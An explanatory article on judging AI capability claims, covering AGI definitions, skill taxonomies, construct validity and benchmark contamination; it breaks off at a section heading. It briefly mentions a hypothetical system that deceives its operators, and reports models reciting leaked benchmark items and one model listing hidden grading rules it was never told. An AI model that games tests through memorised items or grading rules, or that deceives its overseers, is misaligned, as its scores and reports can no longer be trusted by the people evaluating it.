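# Measuring the component skills of AI systems before claiming broad capability

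## What it means to claim that an AI system is generally capable

An AI system has general capability if it does well across most of the cognitive tasks that people can do, including tasks that are unfamiliar to it. Researchers and companies often call such a system artificial general intelligence, or AGI. There are too many tasks to test them all, so researchers use scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to infer what a system can do on other tasks. A claim such as "this model can do the work of a research assistant" therefore rests on several inferences, any of which can be wrong even when the scores are accurate.

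### How the term AGI came into use

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 article on military technologies. He meant systems that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could do almost any industrial or military work that otherwise needs a person's intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001. He was suggesting a title for a book by Ben Goertzel, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The book emphasized learning. An AGI would be able to solve problems it did not know about when its makers built it.

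Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) compared nine definitions of AGI in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* and proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. The scale has two dimensions, generality and depth. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do. Depth, which they call "performance", is how well the system does them compared with people who have the relevant skill.

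| Level | Threshold | Narrow example | General example, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers, image generators | None |
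| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold (protein structure) | None |

A general system is assigned a level when it reaches that level's threshold on most cognitive tasks, though it may perform better on some. Morris and colleagues chose not to specify what percentage counts as "most", and they left others to build the test. Their scheme also measures generality coarsely. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and metrics, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized the scheme in 2025 for treating systems as either narrow or general and proposed five grades of generality instead.

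People still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, partly because they define it differently. Todd's 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?* compares four prominent definitions, including the DeepMind levels. A 2025 definition by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues compares a system with people on ten cognitive capabilities. Geoffrey Hinton's requires a system to be at least as good as people at nearly all cognitive things, and OpenAI's requires it to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Todd concluded that the systems of early 2026 met none of the four, although they were superhuman at some tasks. That verdict is dated because newer models have since replaced those systems, but the definitions still differ in what they require. A system could match people on ten cognitive tests and still be unsuited to most jobs.

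### Performance and capability

Performance, in the sense that matters for reading a benchmark, is how a system scores on the particular items in a test. Capability is what lies behind the score and determines how the system would do on new items. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, explains the difference with mazes. Let π stand for a system, μ for one maze, and R(π, μ) for the result of one attempt, with 1 for a solution and 0 for a failure. The system's performance on that maze is the expected result:

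ψ(π, μ) = E[R(π, μ)]

A benchmark score averages performance over whichever mazes the test's designer picked. Adding a hundred small mazes raises the average without changing the system. A capability-oriented result would be something like the largest maze that the system reliably solves, which should stay the same when the mix of mazes changes. It is also more informative. A score of 80% may mean that a system is good at mazes or that the mazes were trivial, and two systems that both score 99% may perform very differently on harder ones. Burden prefers capability because people evaluate systems to predict what they will do later, on instances that were not in the test.

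*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes using "ability" as a synonym for performance as a common but inaccurate habit in AI. This habit can lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate what a system can do. A system may succeed because its training data contained close copies of the test items, in which case its success is weak evidence that it can handle new ones. A system may also fail at something it can do, for instance because the instructions were poor. For this reason, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) warns that a failed test does not prove the capability absent.

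Adding items to a benchmark does not necessarily make its scores more accurate. In classical test theory, which psychologists developed for people, an observed score is a true score plus random error, and the random error shrinks as the test gets longer. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that AI systems break the assumption of random error because their errors shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding text. If every item in a benchmark has a format that suits one model, adding more items in that format will make the estimate of the model's ability more precise without correcting the bias.

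### One job, several skills

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to review the literature on a drug's side effects. The system must retrieve the relevant papers, reason about why some contradict others, and plan the search, including when to stop. Retrieval, reasoning and planning are component skills, which are abilities that many different tasks use. A task is a piece of work with a definite result, such as extracting the number of patients with liver damage from one trial report. A job is a changing set of tasks, plus the responsibility for noticing which of them need doing.

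The example is close to current practice. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) found 83 empirical studies of language models as support tools for detecting and documenting harmful drug reactions. Scores on single steps can be very high. A version of *LitAutoScreener*, a 2025 tool that uses titles and abstracts to decide which papers belong in a review, was built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and was 99.4% accurate on a set of papers about vaccine safety, missing none of the relevant ones. But screening begins only after someone has run a search, and *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, a study of public health reviews, notes that results with language models had been promising for screening and data extraction but less so for devising search strategies and judging a study's risk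 of bias.

A system could do well on separate tests of all three skills and still get the full review wrong. Suppose it finds nearly every paper that matches a clear query, correctly explains the conflict among six studies, and writes search plans that look sensible to experts. For the full review, it plans to search for the drug's name together with the name of the suspected side effect, and it retrieves almost everything that matches. But many trials report side effects only in a table deep in the paper and never mention them in the abstract. The abstracts that do name the side effect come mostly from trials that found it, so the system overstates the risk even though it weighs these papers soundly. Each step would have passed its own test, but the system didn't revise its plan in response to the papers it retrieved, and none of the three tests covered that.

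Gumus (2026), in *EvidenceAgentBench*, offers real data on a similar job. The benchmark has 65 treatment questions from 50 recent reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. An agent, meaning a language model that can use tools over many steps, searches two databases of medical papers and submits an answer, and another model grades it on points that include harms and the certainty of the evidence. In October 2026 Gumus ran four agents built on open-weight models (models that anyone can download). They rarely misjudged the certainty of the evidence by more than one level: it happened in 2% to 4% of runs. Yet in 19% to 33% of runs their wording of the conclusion did not fit the certainty, and most of these answers were too strong. In 92% of those cases the same answer had named an acceptable level of certainty. The right judgement was there and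 did not carry over into the sentence a doctor would read. (Gumus drafted the grading criteria alone, and no physician had yet checked them.)

Retrieval mattered more than anything else in these runs. Only 2.3% of answers failed when the agent had read the current Cochrane review, compared with 29.8% when it had never retrieved the review. Harder questions might explain part of that gap, but even on the same question, runs scored higher when the agent had read the review. When Gumus ran 40 of the questions with agents that could not see the review or anything published after its literature search, mean scores fell from 0.82–0.88 to 0.32–0.57. The high scores thus largely reflect how well an agent finds and reports somebody else's synthesis. If no recent review of the drug exists, the hospital wants the agent to write a new synthesis, which is a different task.

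### The harness around the model

Part of that fall came from a limit of 40 messages per question. Of the 160 runs without the review, 43 ended without submitting an answer. When Gumus doubled the limit for three of the agents on the 24 questions where it had cut an agent off, the mean score rose by about 0.29 for two of the three, and the earlier ranking no longer held.

A message limit is part of the harness, the software that supplies a model's instructions, tools, memory and retries. The harness can matter as much as the model. *ReviewPilot* (2026) compared three ways of extracting data from papers for literature reviews, using the same set of models in each. It measured the share of entries that were fully correct and came with an excerpt located in the paper. That share was about 0.70 to 0.71 with the ReviewPilot software and 0.41 to 0.45 with a rival system called AgentSLR. A single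 prompt, with almost no harness, reached 0.53 to 0.56, which was better than AgentSLR's more elaborate harness.

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, since that is what people will use. They accept the awkward consequence that the intelligence we attribute to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. A question about a historical event tests memory in a system without internet access and searching in one with it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) adds that the prompts, scaffolding and computing budgets in benchmark runs often differ from those in real products. The claim "The model can review drug literature" is therefore incomplete without the harness and computing budget.

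### From a score to general capability

Four inferences separate a test result from a claim of general capability, and each needs evidence that the one before it does not supply.

A high score on retrieval questions supports a claim about retrieval only if the test has construct validity, meaning that its scores are evidence about the skill it names. This requires new items the model cannot have seen in training, several phrasings of each, and some knowledge of how hard they are. It also requires scoring that shows what went wrong. For data extraction, *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) separately grades whether the system detected that a paper held relevant data, whether it produced the right number of records, and whether their contents were correct. In a review of side effects, a system that overlooks a table of harms needs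 a different repair from one that misreads a dose, but a single accuracy figure would not distinguish the two errors.

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) tested 57 agents on complete research projects and, separately, on literature search, question answering and review tables. On the complete projects, the best agents finished about 70% of the steps on average, but at most 5% of projects had every step done. If a project has ten steps and each succeeds independently with probability 0.7, all ten succeed with probability 0.7^10, or about 3%. The best models in that test were of the GPT-5 generation, and later ones are much better, but even very reliable agents can often fail on longer projects. At 99% per step, ten steps all succeed 90% of the time and a hundred steps 37%. Real steps are not independent. An agent that catches its own mistakes will beat this estimate, and a bad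 search at the start can spoil everything after it. Finding out which of these happens requires a test in which the system has to work from its own earlier output.

**From combined skills to a job.** This inference calls for end-to-end evaluation, which tests a whole piece of work from start to finish. Burnell and colleagues, who propose a set of tests for separate cognitive faculties, write that such tests are "not a substitute" for it. They see the two as complementary, because component tests help explain why a system fails and end-to-end tests inform the decision to deploy it. The hospital would want to see complete reviews, judged by people who know the drug, and more than one attempt at each. Gumus's four agents averaged 0.84 to 0.90 when they could find the Cochrane review, but all three attempts reached the pass mark on 71% to 89% of questions. The hospital would also have to count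 the work that people still do around the system. If a pharmacist rewrites every search the system proposes, the system has not taken over the review. Hernández-Orallo, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the OECD (an intergovernmental economic organisation), describes "incomplete automation", in which a task looks fully automated but people have taken on new subtasks to keep it going.

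Success at one task has been a poor guide to success at similar tasks. Hernández-Orallo points out that computers reached superhuman chess in the late 1990s but needed about 20 more years, and a completely different method, to do the same in Go. Today's language models are far broader than a chess program, so their success at some tasks is better evidence of general capability, but that conclusion still requires testing them on a wide sample of work not selected for ease of grading, and on tasks that are new to them. Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new skills as essential to generality, because no developer can prepare a system for every use in advance. They also note that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system cannot is enough to show that it falls short of a level of capability, while showing that it has reached that level requires a broad test to which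 examiners keep adding new tasks, and even then the conclusion holds only for practical purposes.

### Why safety warnings depend on capability claims

Warnings that AI systems may cause serious harm usually take the form "if systems can do X, harm Y becomes possible," and the first half is a capability claim. Morris and colleagues link risks to their levels in this way. They expect large-scale job displacement around the Expert level, and they place the most extreme risks, such as a system that outperforms its operators across many fields and deceives them, mainly at the Virtuoso and Superhuman levels. Companies have built similar conditions into policy. The AI developer Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy names dangerous capabilities and specifies protective measures for each level of risk. If the company misjudges a capability, it will introduce the measures too late or unnecessarily.

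Burden worries mainly that a flawed evaluation will falsely reassure people, leading them to trust a system in a setting where its failures do harm. Todd has the opposite worry, that calling current systems AGI is "rhetorically deflationary" because listeners see a world much like last year's and conclude that AGI was never a big deal. Todd offers no measurements to support this claim about how audiences react.

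Warning that a system is dangerous requires different evidence from claiming that it would be useful to an employer. A system that completes only one in twenty literature reviews is useless to a hospital. But one success in twenty may be enough for an attacker who can try to break into a computer network as often as they like.

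## How general ability is divided into component skills

The hospital's literature review drew on three skills. A claim of general capability covers many more, and researchers have not agreed on a list. The best-known lists all borrow from psychology but differ in which skills they include, how much weight they give each one and which people a system has to match. The same system can therefore look close to general capability on one list and far from it on another.

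### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Psychologists derived their categories mainly by factor analysis. They gave many people many different tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people did well. If people who score high on one vocabulary test also score high on other word tests, but less reliably on puzzles about rotating shapes, the word tests probably draw on a distinct ability. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that scores on very different mental tests tend to rise together and proposed one general ability, *g*, to explain this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single statistical factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores on a set of tests.

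The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory combines both findings in a hierarchy. General ability is at the top, broad abilities are in the middle, and narrow abilities such as associative memory are at the bottom. Two of the broad abilities are fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallized knowledge, which they build up by learning. The number of categories a researcher needs depends on the purpose. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) examines how reliance on AI might change human thinking, and includes only those two abilities because more would make the equations hard to handle. Researchers need a finer division to find out which abilities an AI system lacks.

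### Ten areas and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the range of its mental skills and how good it is at them. Yoshua Bengio is a co-author, and this is the ten-part definition that Todd compared with three others. The paper adapts the broad abilities of CHC theory into ten areas, each worth 10% of an "AGI Score", and a score of 100% means AGI. Each area is divided into narrower abilities that are each worth some of its points. In one planning task, for example, the system has to plan a 14-day trip to three cities when only some of them have direct flights between them. In a memory task, it has to recall the name of a person it met yesterday.

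In October 2025 they published scores for two OpenAI models. Each area has a maximum of ten points.

| Area | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, spelling | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, inferring what others believe | 0 | 7 |
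| Working memory | Holding and updating text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning lasting information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling stored knowledge fluently and without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
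| Speed | Reading, writing, calculating and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing account for 17 of the 30 points that separate the models. Handling images and sound accounts for another 12, including two of the points for working memory. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage because neither could keep learning from experience after training.

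The retrieval row concerns knowledge that a model absorbed in training, and GPT-5 lost all four of the points reserved for avoiding made-up facts. The hospital would use "retrieval" to mean finding papers in a database, which is not on the list. Hendrycks and colleagues treat search tools as a workaround for poor memory, one of several ways a strength can mask a weakness.

The percentages are less exact than they look. The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can test a model and grade it by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders may score the same model differently. In August 2026 their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models have replaced both, so GPT-5's score of 57% describes a system from August 2025 and is weak evidence of what AI can do now.

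Khoja, who co-wrote the paper, gave a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030 (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*). Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary research and engineering to close most of the gaps, with one breakthrough still needed for long-term memory storage. But a model could pass 95% with little more than half marks on memory storage if it did everything else perfectly.

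### Why a total can mislead

Suppose system A scores 90% in each of the ten areas, and system B scores 100% in nine areas and nothing in long-term memory storage. Their averages are the same:

A: (10 × 90%) / 10 = 90%

B: (9 × 100% + 0%) / 10 = 90%

In the hospital, system A would make occasional mistakes at every stage of the review. System B would work flawlessly all day but forget the pharmacist's corrections and the reasons for excluding each paper by the next morning. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this case, where a system scores 90% but has a form of "amnesia", and recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total.

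Using the lowest area score instead of the average would separate the two systems, which would score 90% and 0%. But it would also give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero, hiding all the progress between them.

Another problem is that the overall score depends on how the areas are weighted. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted them equally to reward breadth, and they say that other weights could be reasonable. Planning carries one point in a hundred, so a system that could not plan at all could score 99%. The choice of areas matters even more. GPT-5 earned 36 of 40 points, or 90%, on knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, but 21 of 60, or 35%, on the other six areas. The same measurements could therefore support a claim that GPT-5 is close to human level or far from it, depending on which areas are counted.

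*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes this the main argument for taking a list from existing theory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that if the list is fixed in advance, nobody can drop the areas where a system does badly without openly revising the definition. The same paper separates the origin of CHC theory, which predates the dispute over AGI, from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests and weight them for AI. The theory's long history lends no support to those decisions. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on CHC theory but proposes a very different generality score:

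G = 0.5 × (average cognitive score) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor score)

A system with perfect scores for thinking and zero for sensing and moving would get 0.5 overall. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills and touch, so a system with no body could reach 100% on their scale.

Even when areas are weighted equally, a weakness that affects several of them counts more than once. A system that handles images and sound poorly loses points in visual and auditory processing, and again in working memory, where eight of the ten points involve images, sound or a mixture of formats. It may also lose points for reasoning. GPT-5 earned only two of the four points for induction (working out a rule from examples), and Khoja and Hiscott suspect this was mostly due to poor perception. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of visual patterns, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when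 given text descriptions of the puzzles instead of images.

Researchers call a profile like GPT-5's jagged because its strengths and weaknesses differ so widely. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics but no lasting memory, a combination few well-educated adults have. On *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that each combine several cognitive skills, even models with similar overall scores had visibly different profiles across seven categories.

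### Percentile profiles

Burnell and colleagues' March 2026 framework divides general ability into ten faculties and does not combine them into a total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions, which include planning and resisting habitual responses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite faculties that require a system to use several of the basic ones together. They hypothesize that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

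They propose measuring the faculties in three stages:

1. **Test the system.** Examiners give it a broad set of tasks, each aimed at a particular ability. The tasks should be held out, meaning that they stay private so that the answers cannot end up in the training data. They should vary in format and difficulty, and an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results.
2. **Test people.** A large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school degree.
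3. **Build a profile.** For each faculty, examiners calculate the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms. A system that beats 70% of people at reasoning and 20% at learning is at the 70th percentile in one and the 20th in the other.

Examiners should also report the uncertainty of each estimate, which can be large. A task may measure something other than the intended faculty, and a system may give very different answers when it repeats the same task.

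Burnell and colleagues interpret a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would meet this standard. Human abilities correlate, so the real share is higher, but a typical adult would still fail. A system could therefore fall short of the standard and still be more capable overall than most people in the sample.

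A percentile profile only partly solves the averaging problem, because examiners still need one score per faculty. Executive functions alone cover six abilities: goal setting, planning, inhibitory control, cognitive flexibility, conflict resolution and working memory. If the six counted equally, a system that could not plan but was perfect at the other five would score 83%. The failure would probably also show up in problem solving, a composite faculty that relies heavily on planning.

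The framework is still a proposal. The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems, and many of the necessary tests did not exist when it was published. Burnell and colleagues announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties, out of ten, with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions (which include planning) and social cognition.

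### Levels described in words

The OECD published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025 for policymakers, who may not be able to interpret benchmark scores. The indicators divide ability into nine scales: language; vision; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; and two for physical skills, manipulation and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, each with a written description. At level 2 of the language scale, a system produces grammatical sentences and has basic problem-solving ability. At level 5, it recognises tone and humour and can learn any language from a small amount of data.

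OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales. They used test results where available and otherwise their own judgement. In ratings finalised in November 2024, they put the best language models at about level 3 for language and for knowledge, learning and memory, and GPT-4o at level 2 for social interaction. Problem solving did not fit a single level, because language models could accept problems in everyday words, a level 3 ability, but the kinds of problems they could handle were closer to level 1.

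These ratings are now two years old and predate GPT-5. The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026. In the European Commission's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, the OECD team says its two priorities for that year are updating the indicators and linking AI capabilities to job tasks. A 2026 OECD working paper compares the nine indicators with what different occupations require.

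The OECD suggests that level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. But its ratings record the best that any AI can do on each scale, whether that AI is a chatbot, a robot or specialised planning software. Nine different systems could each reach level 5 on one scale without any of them being general. To claim that a particular system meets the benchmark, evaluators would need to rate that system on all nine scales.

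### Where the lists disagree

The three lists place the same abilities quite differently.

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 1% of the total | One of six abilities within executive functions | Part of problem solving |
| Speed | 10% of the total | Outside the ten faculties | No scale of its own |
| Social skills | Spread over several areas | A composite faculty | A scale of its own |
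| Physical skills | Left out | Motor control, within generation | Two scales: manipulation and robotic intelligence |
| Human standard | A well-educated adult | A representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education | Average or expert, depending on the scale |

Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their list of faculties because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking, but they still want examiners to measure it for every faculty. Removing the speed area from the Hendrycks scheme would raise GPT-5's score only from 57% to 60%. However, a slow system that was otherwise perfect would rise from about 90% to 100%, and would then count as AGI.

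The result can also depend on which people a system is compared with. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on their list, including calculus, which many adults who finished secondary school have not done. A system could therefore score above the median of Burnell's sample in mathematics and still lose points on the Hendrycks list, without either result being wrong.

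Deciding what to leave out is sometimes a judgement that no test could settle. The OECD's experts drafted a tenth indicator, for consciousness, but the OECD left it out of the 2025 release. Other researchers use longer lists, such as one of 18 scales for task demands and another of 18 workplace capabilities.

### Whether human categories fit machines

Computer scientists have long objected that tests made for people can mislead when a machine takes them. Elliott's *Building an assessment of artificial intelligence capabilities*, written after an OECD workshop in 2020, explains that any test samples a few abilities and leaves the examiner to assume the rest. This is usually safe with people, because someone who can explain a contract today will remember tomorrow that they read it. The same assumption can fail with AI systems. GPT-5, for example, scored full marks for reading and zero for storing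 memories. Examiners of AI therefore have to test abilities they would take for granted in an adult, such as common sense or learning from a single example. Elliott proposed combining human tests with tests of abilities that AI systems typically lack, and adding complex real-world tasks.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, so a definition has to start with them. They also test many narrow abilities directly, including common sense, so they have to assume less. Burnell and colleagues reply that their faculties describe what a system can accomplish, whatever mechanism it uses. They expect some human faculties not to matter for machines, and note that AI systems already have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving distances with lasers. They avoid dividing memory into long-term and short-term stores because that division may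 be specific to human brains. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, base a fifth of their total score on long-term memory.

These replies are convincing when a company claims that its system can match people, because it makes sense to test such a claim on the abilities people have. They are less convincing when the aim is to explain a failure. A poor score on a puzzle of coloured squares may reflect weak reasoning in a person but poor visual perception in a model, and an engineer who treated the score as a measure of reasoning would try to fix the wrong thing. Burnell and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have not yet shown how a weakness in each faculty affects practical work.

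Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, and one of them, Kevin McGrew, helped develop it. They also refer readers to work critical of the theory, including a 2019 article by Canivez and Youngstrom. Much of the wider dispute concerns *g*. Krakauer distinguishes the correlation between scores, which psychologists have found in many sets of tests, from the idea that a single mental capacity causes it. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that scores would also correlate if different tests drew on overlapping sets of processes. If Thomson was right, human abilities group together because of the processes they happen to share, and there is no reason to expect the same groupings in a machine.

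Researchers study how skills group together in AI systems by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analyzed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. Krakauer built on their work to see whether the pattern changes over time. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation, far more than in people. This figure is high partly because early models did badly on everything and later ones did well, which makes any two benchmarks correlate, just as shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children of different ages. Krakauer therefore also compared models from the same period, using four benchmarks. One factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among four models released from September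 2024 on, when companies began to train models specifically for reasoning. As Krakauer says, four models are far too few to establish a trend. If the drop is real, a model's score on one skill has become a poorer guide to its other skills, and there is more reason to measure each skill separately.

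## How to tell whether a test measures the skill it names

Separate scores for separate skills are useful only if each test has construct validity, meaning that its score is evidence about the skill the test is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for things they cannot observe directly, such as personality, which they call constructs. Reasoning is also a construct, unlike accuracy on the exercises in a particular algebra textbook, which anyone can measure by counting the correct answers.

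A test can be valid for one conclusion and invalid for another. Cronbach and Meehl wrote in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Someone might conclude from its score that the model would also do well on textbook linear algebra questions, or that it reasons as well as a human expert. The second conclusion needs much more evidence, because human reasoning includes common sense and adaptability, and Olympiad problems reveal little about either.

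### The parts of construct validity

Content validity is the degree to which a test's items cover the whole skill. GPQA, for example, tests graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry with multiple-choice questions. Experts wrote the questions and do much better on them than non-experts, so the questions seem to need specialised knowledge. But the experts may have left out whole topics, and Salaudeen and colleagues recommend mapping the questions against each field to find out.

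A test has ecological validity if it resembles the conditions in which people would use the skill, and predictive validity if its scores forecast how a system will do later. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, illustrates both. Each task gives a model a real software project and a description of a problem, usually a bug, and automated tests check the model's fix. In a real project, the people who maintain the software also have to accept the fix. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written fixes without telling them who or what had written each one. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that they would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the automated tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human fixes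 that the projects had adopted. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and the models could not revise their work after feedback, which a human programmer would do. METR therefore warns against reading the scores literally, but does not treat the result as a limit on what the models can do.

A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same skill, and discriminant validity if it agrees less closely with tests of different skills. Agreement between tests is easy to find among AI systems. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a large set of public benchmark results and found that larger models did better on so many tests that the main "ability" in a standard statistical model mostly reflected the size of the AI models. Two reasoning benchmarks could therefore rank models in the same order just because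 larger models do better on both. Discriminant validity is harder to show. According to its creators, GSM8K, a benchmark of primary-school word problems, is difficult because it requires both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and a single score cannot separate the two.

### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often benchmark creators provide this kind of evidence. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing and found 2,189 papers that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, to narrow these to 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers then kept 445 and recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, where its tasks came from, how it scored answers and what its creators claimed. Two reviewers independently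 read a random sample of 46 papers to show how much these records depended on the reviewer.

| Finding | Share of benchmarks | Agreement between two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Defined what they measured | 78.2% | 54% |
| Used a contested definition (among those with one) | 47.8% | 49% |
| Treated the skill as a composite of several parts | 61.2% | 59% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% | 54% |
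| Compared results with other benchmarks of similar skills | 35.2% | 61% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% | 80% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | Not reported |

Reasoning was one of the most common subjects, tested by 18.5% of benchmarks. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Reviewers found only 23 papers that compared their results with those from a more realistic setting, although they considered another 119 benchmarks realistic in themselves.

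The reviewers also judged that the claims in 435 papers fit the definition the paper used, while those in 18 did not. This suggests that much of the overreach happens after publication, when a company or journalist quotes a mathematics score as evidence of general reasoning.

The percentages are rough. Reviewers agreed 54% of the time on whether a paper defines its subject, a yes-or-no question on which two people answering at random would agree half the time. Average agreement over all questions was 68%. The review covers only conference papers through 2024, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and the many tests of AI agents from 2025 and 2026. It is still good evidence that weak justification was common.

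Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who create benchmarks:

1. Define the skill, including what the definition leaves out.
2. Measure that skill and nothing else.
3. Choose items that represent the full range of relevant tasks.
4. Explain the limitations of any reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models, and report the uncertainty of each score.
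7. Analyse errors to see whether they come from the skill in question.
8. Explain why the score is evidence about the skill.

They apply the list to GSM8K and find it generally valid for primary-school mathematics. One small repair they suggest is to have the model give its answer as a formula and let the scoring software do the arithmetic, so that a multiplication error no longer counts as a failure of reasoning.

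### Contamination

Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data, inflates a score. Developers can look for copies before training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes a search for any run of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that a training document shares with a benchmark question. The developers then scored each match and removed the closest ones. This search cannot find paraphrased or translated questions. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a more thorough check, in which a language model examines each suspicious pair of training and test items for paraphrases, leaked answers and leaked methods.

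Outsiders usually cannot see a model's training data, so they look for traces of it in what the model writes. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test of four base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained further as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models went on to write other questions from the same test, with correct answers, that were not in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval with their official solutions, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. One recited problem contained the original's misspelling of "example". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

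The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's fell only from 77.95 to 76.48. The recalculated score is a penalty, not an estimate of ability. ERNIE's HumanEval score dropped from 100 to 3.66, but it could probably have solved some of those problems without seeing them first. The method can also miss contamination, because a model may have learned from a test item without reciting it.

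A model can learn a test's grading rules as well as its questions. The researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. When they asked it to list its instructions, it included the exact ranges for all four voices, which the hidden tests checked but the instructions had never mentioned.

### Unrepresentative items

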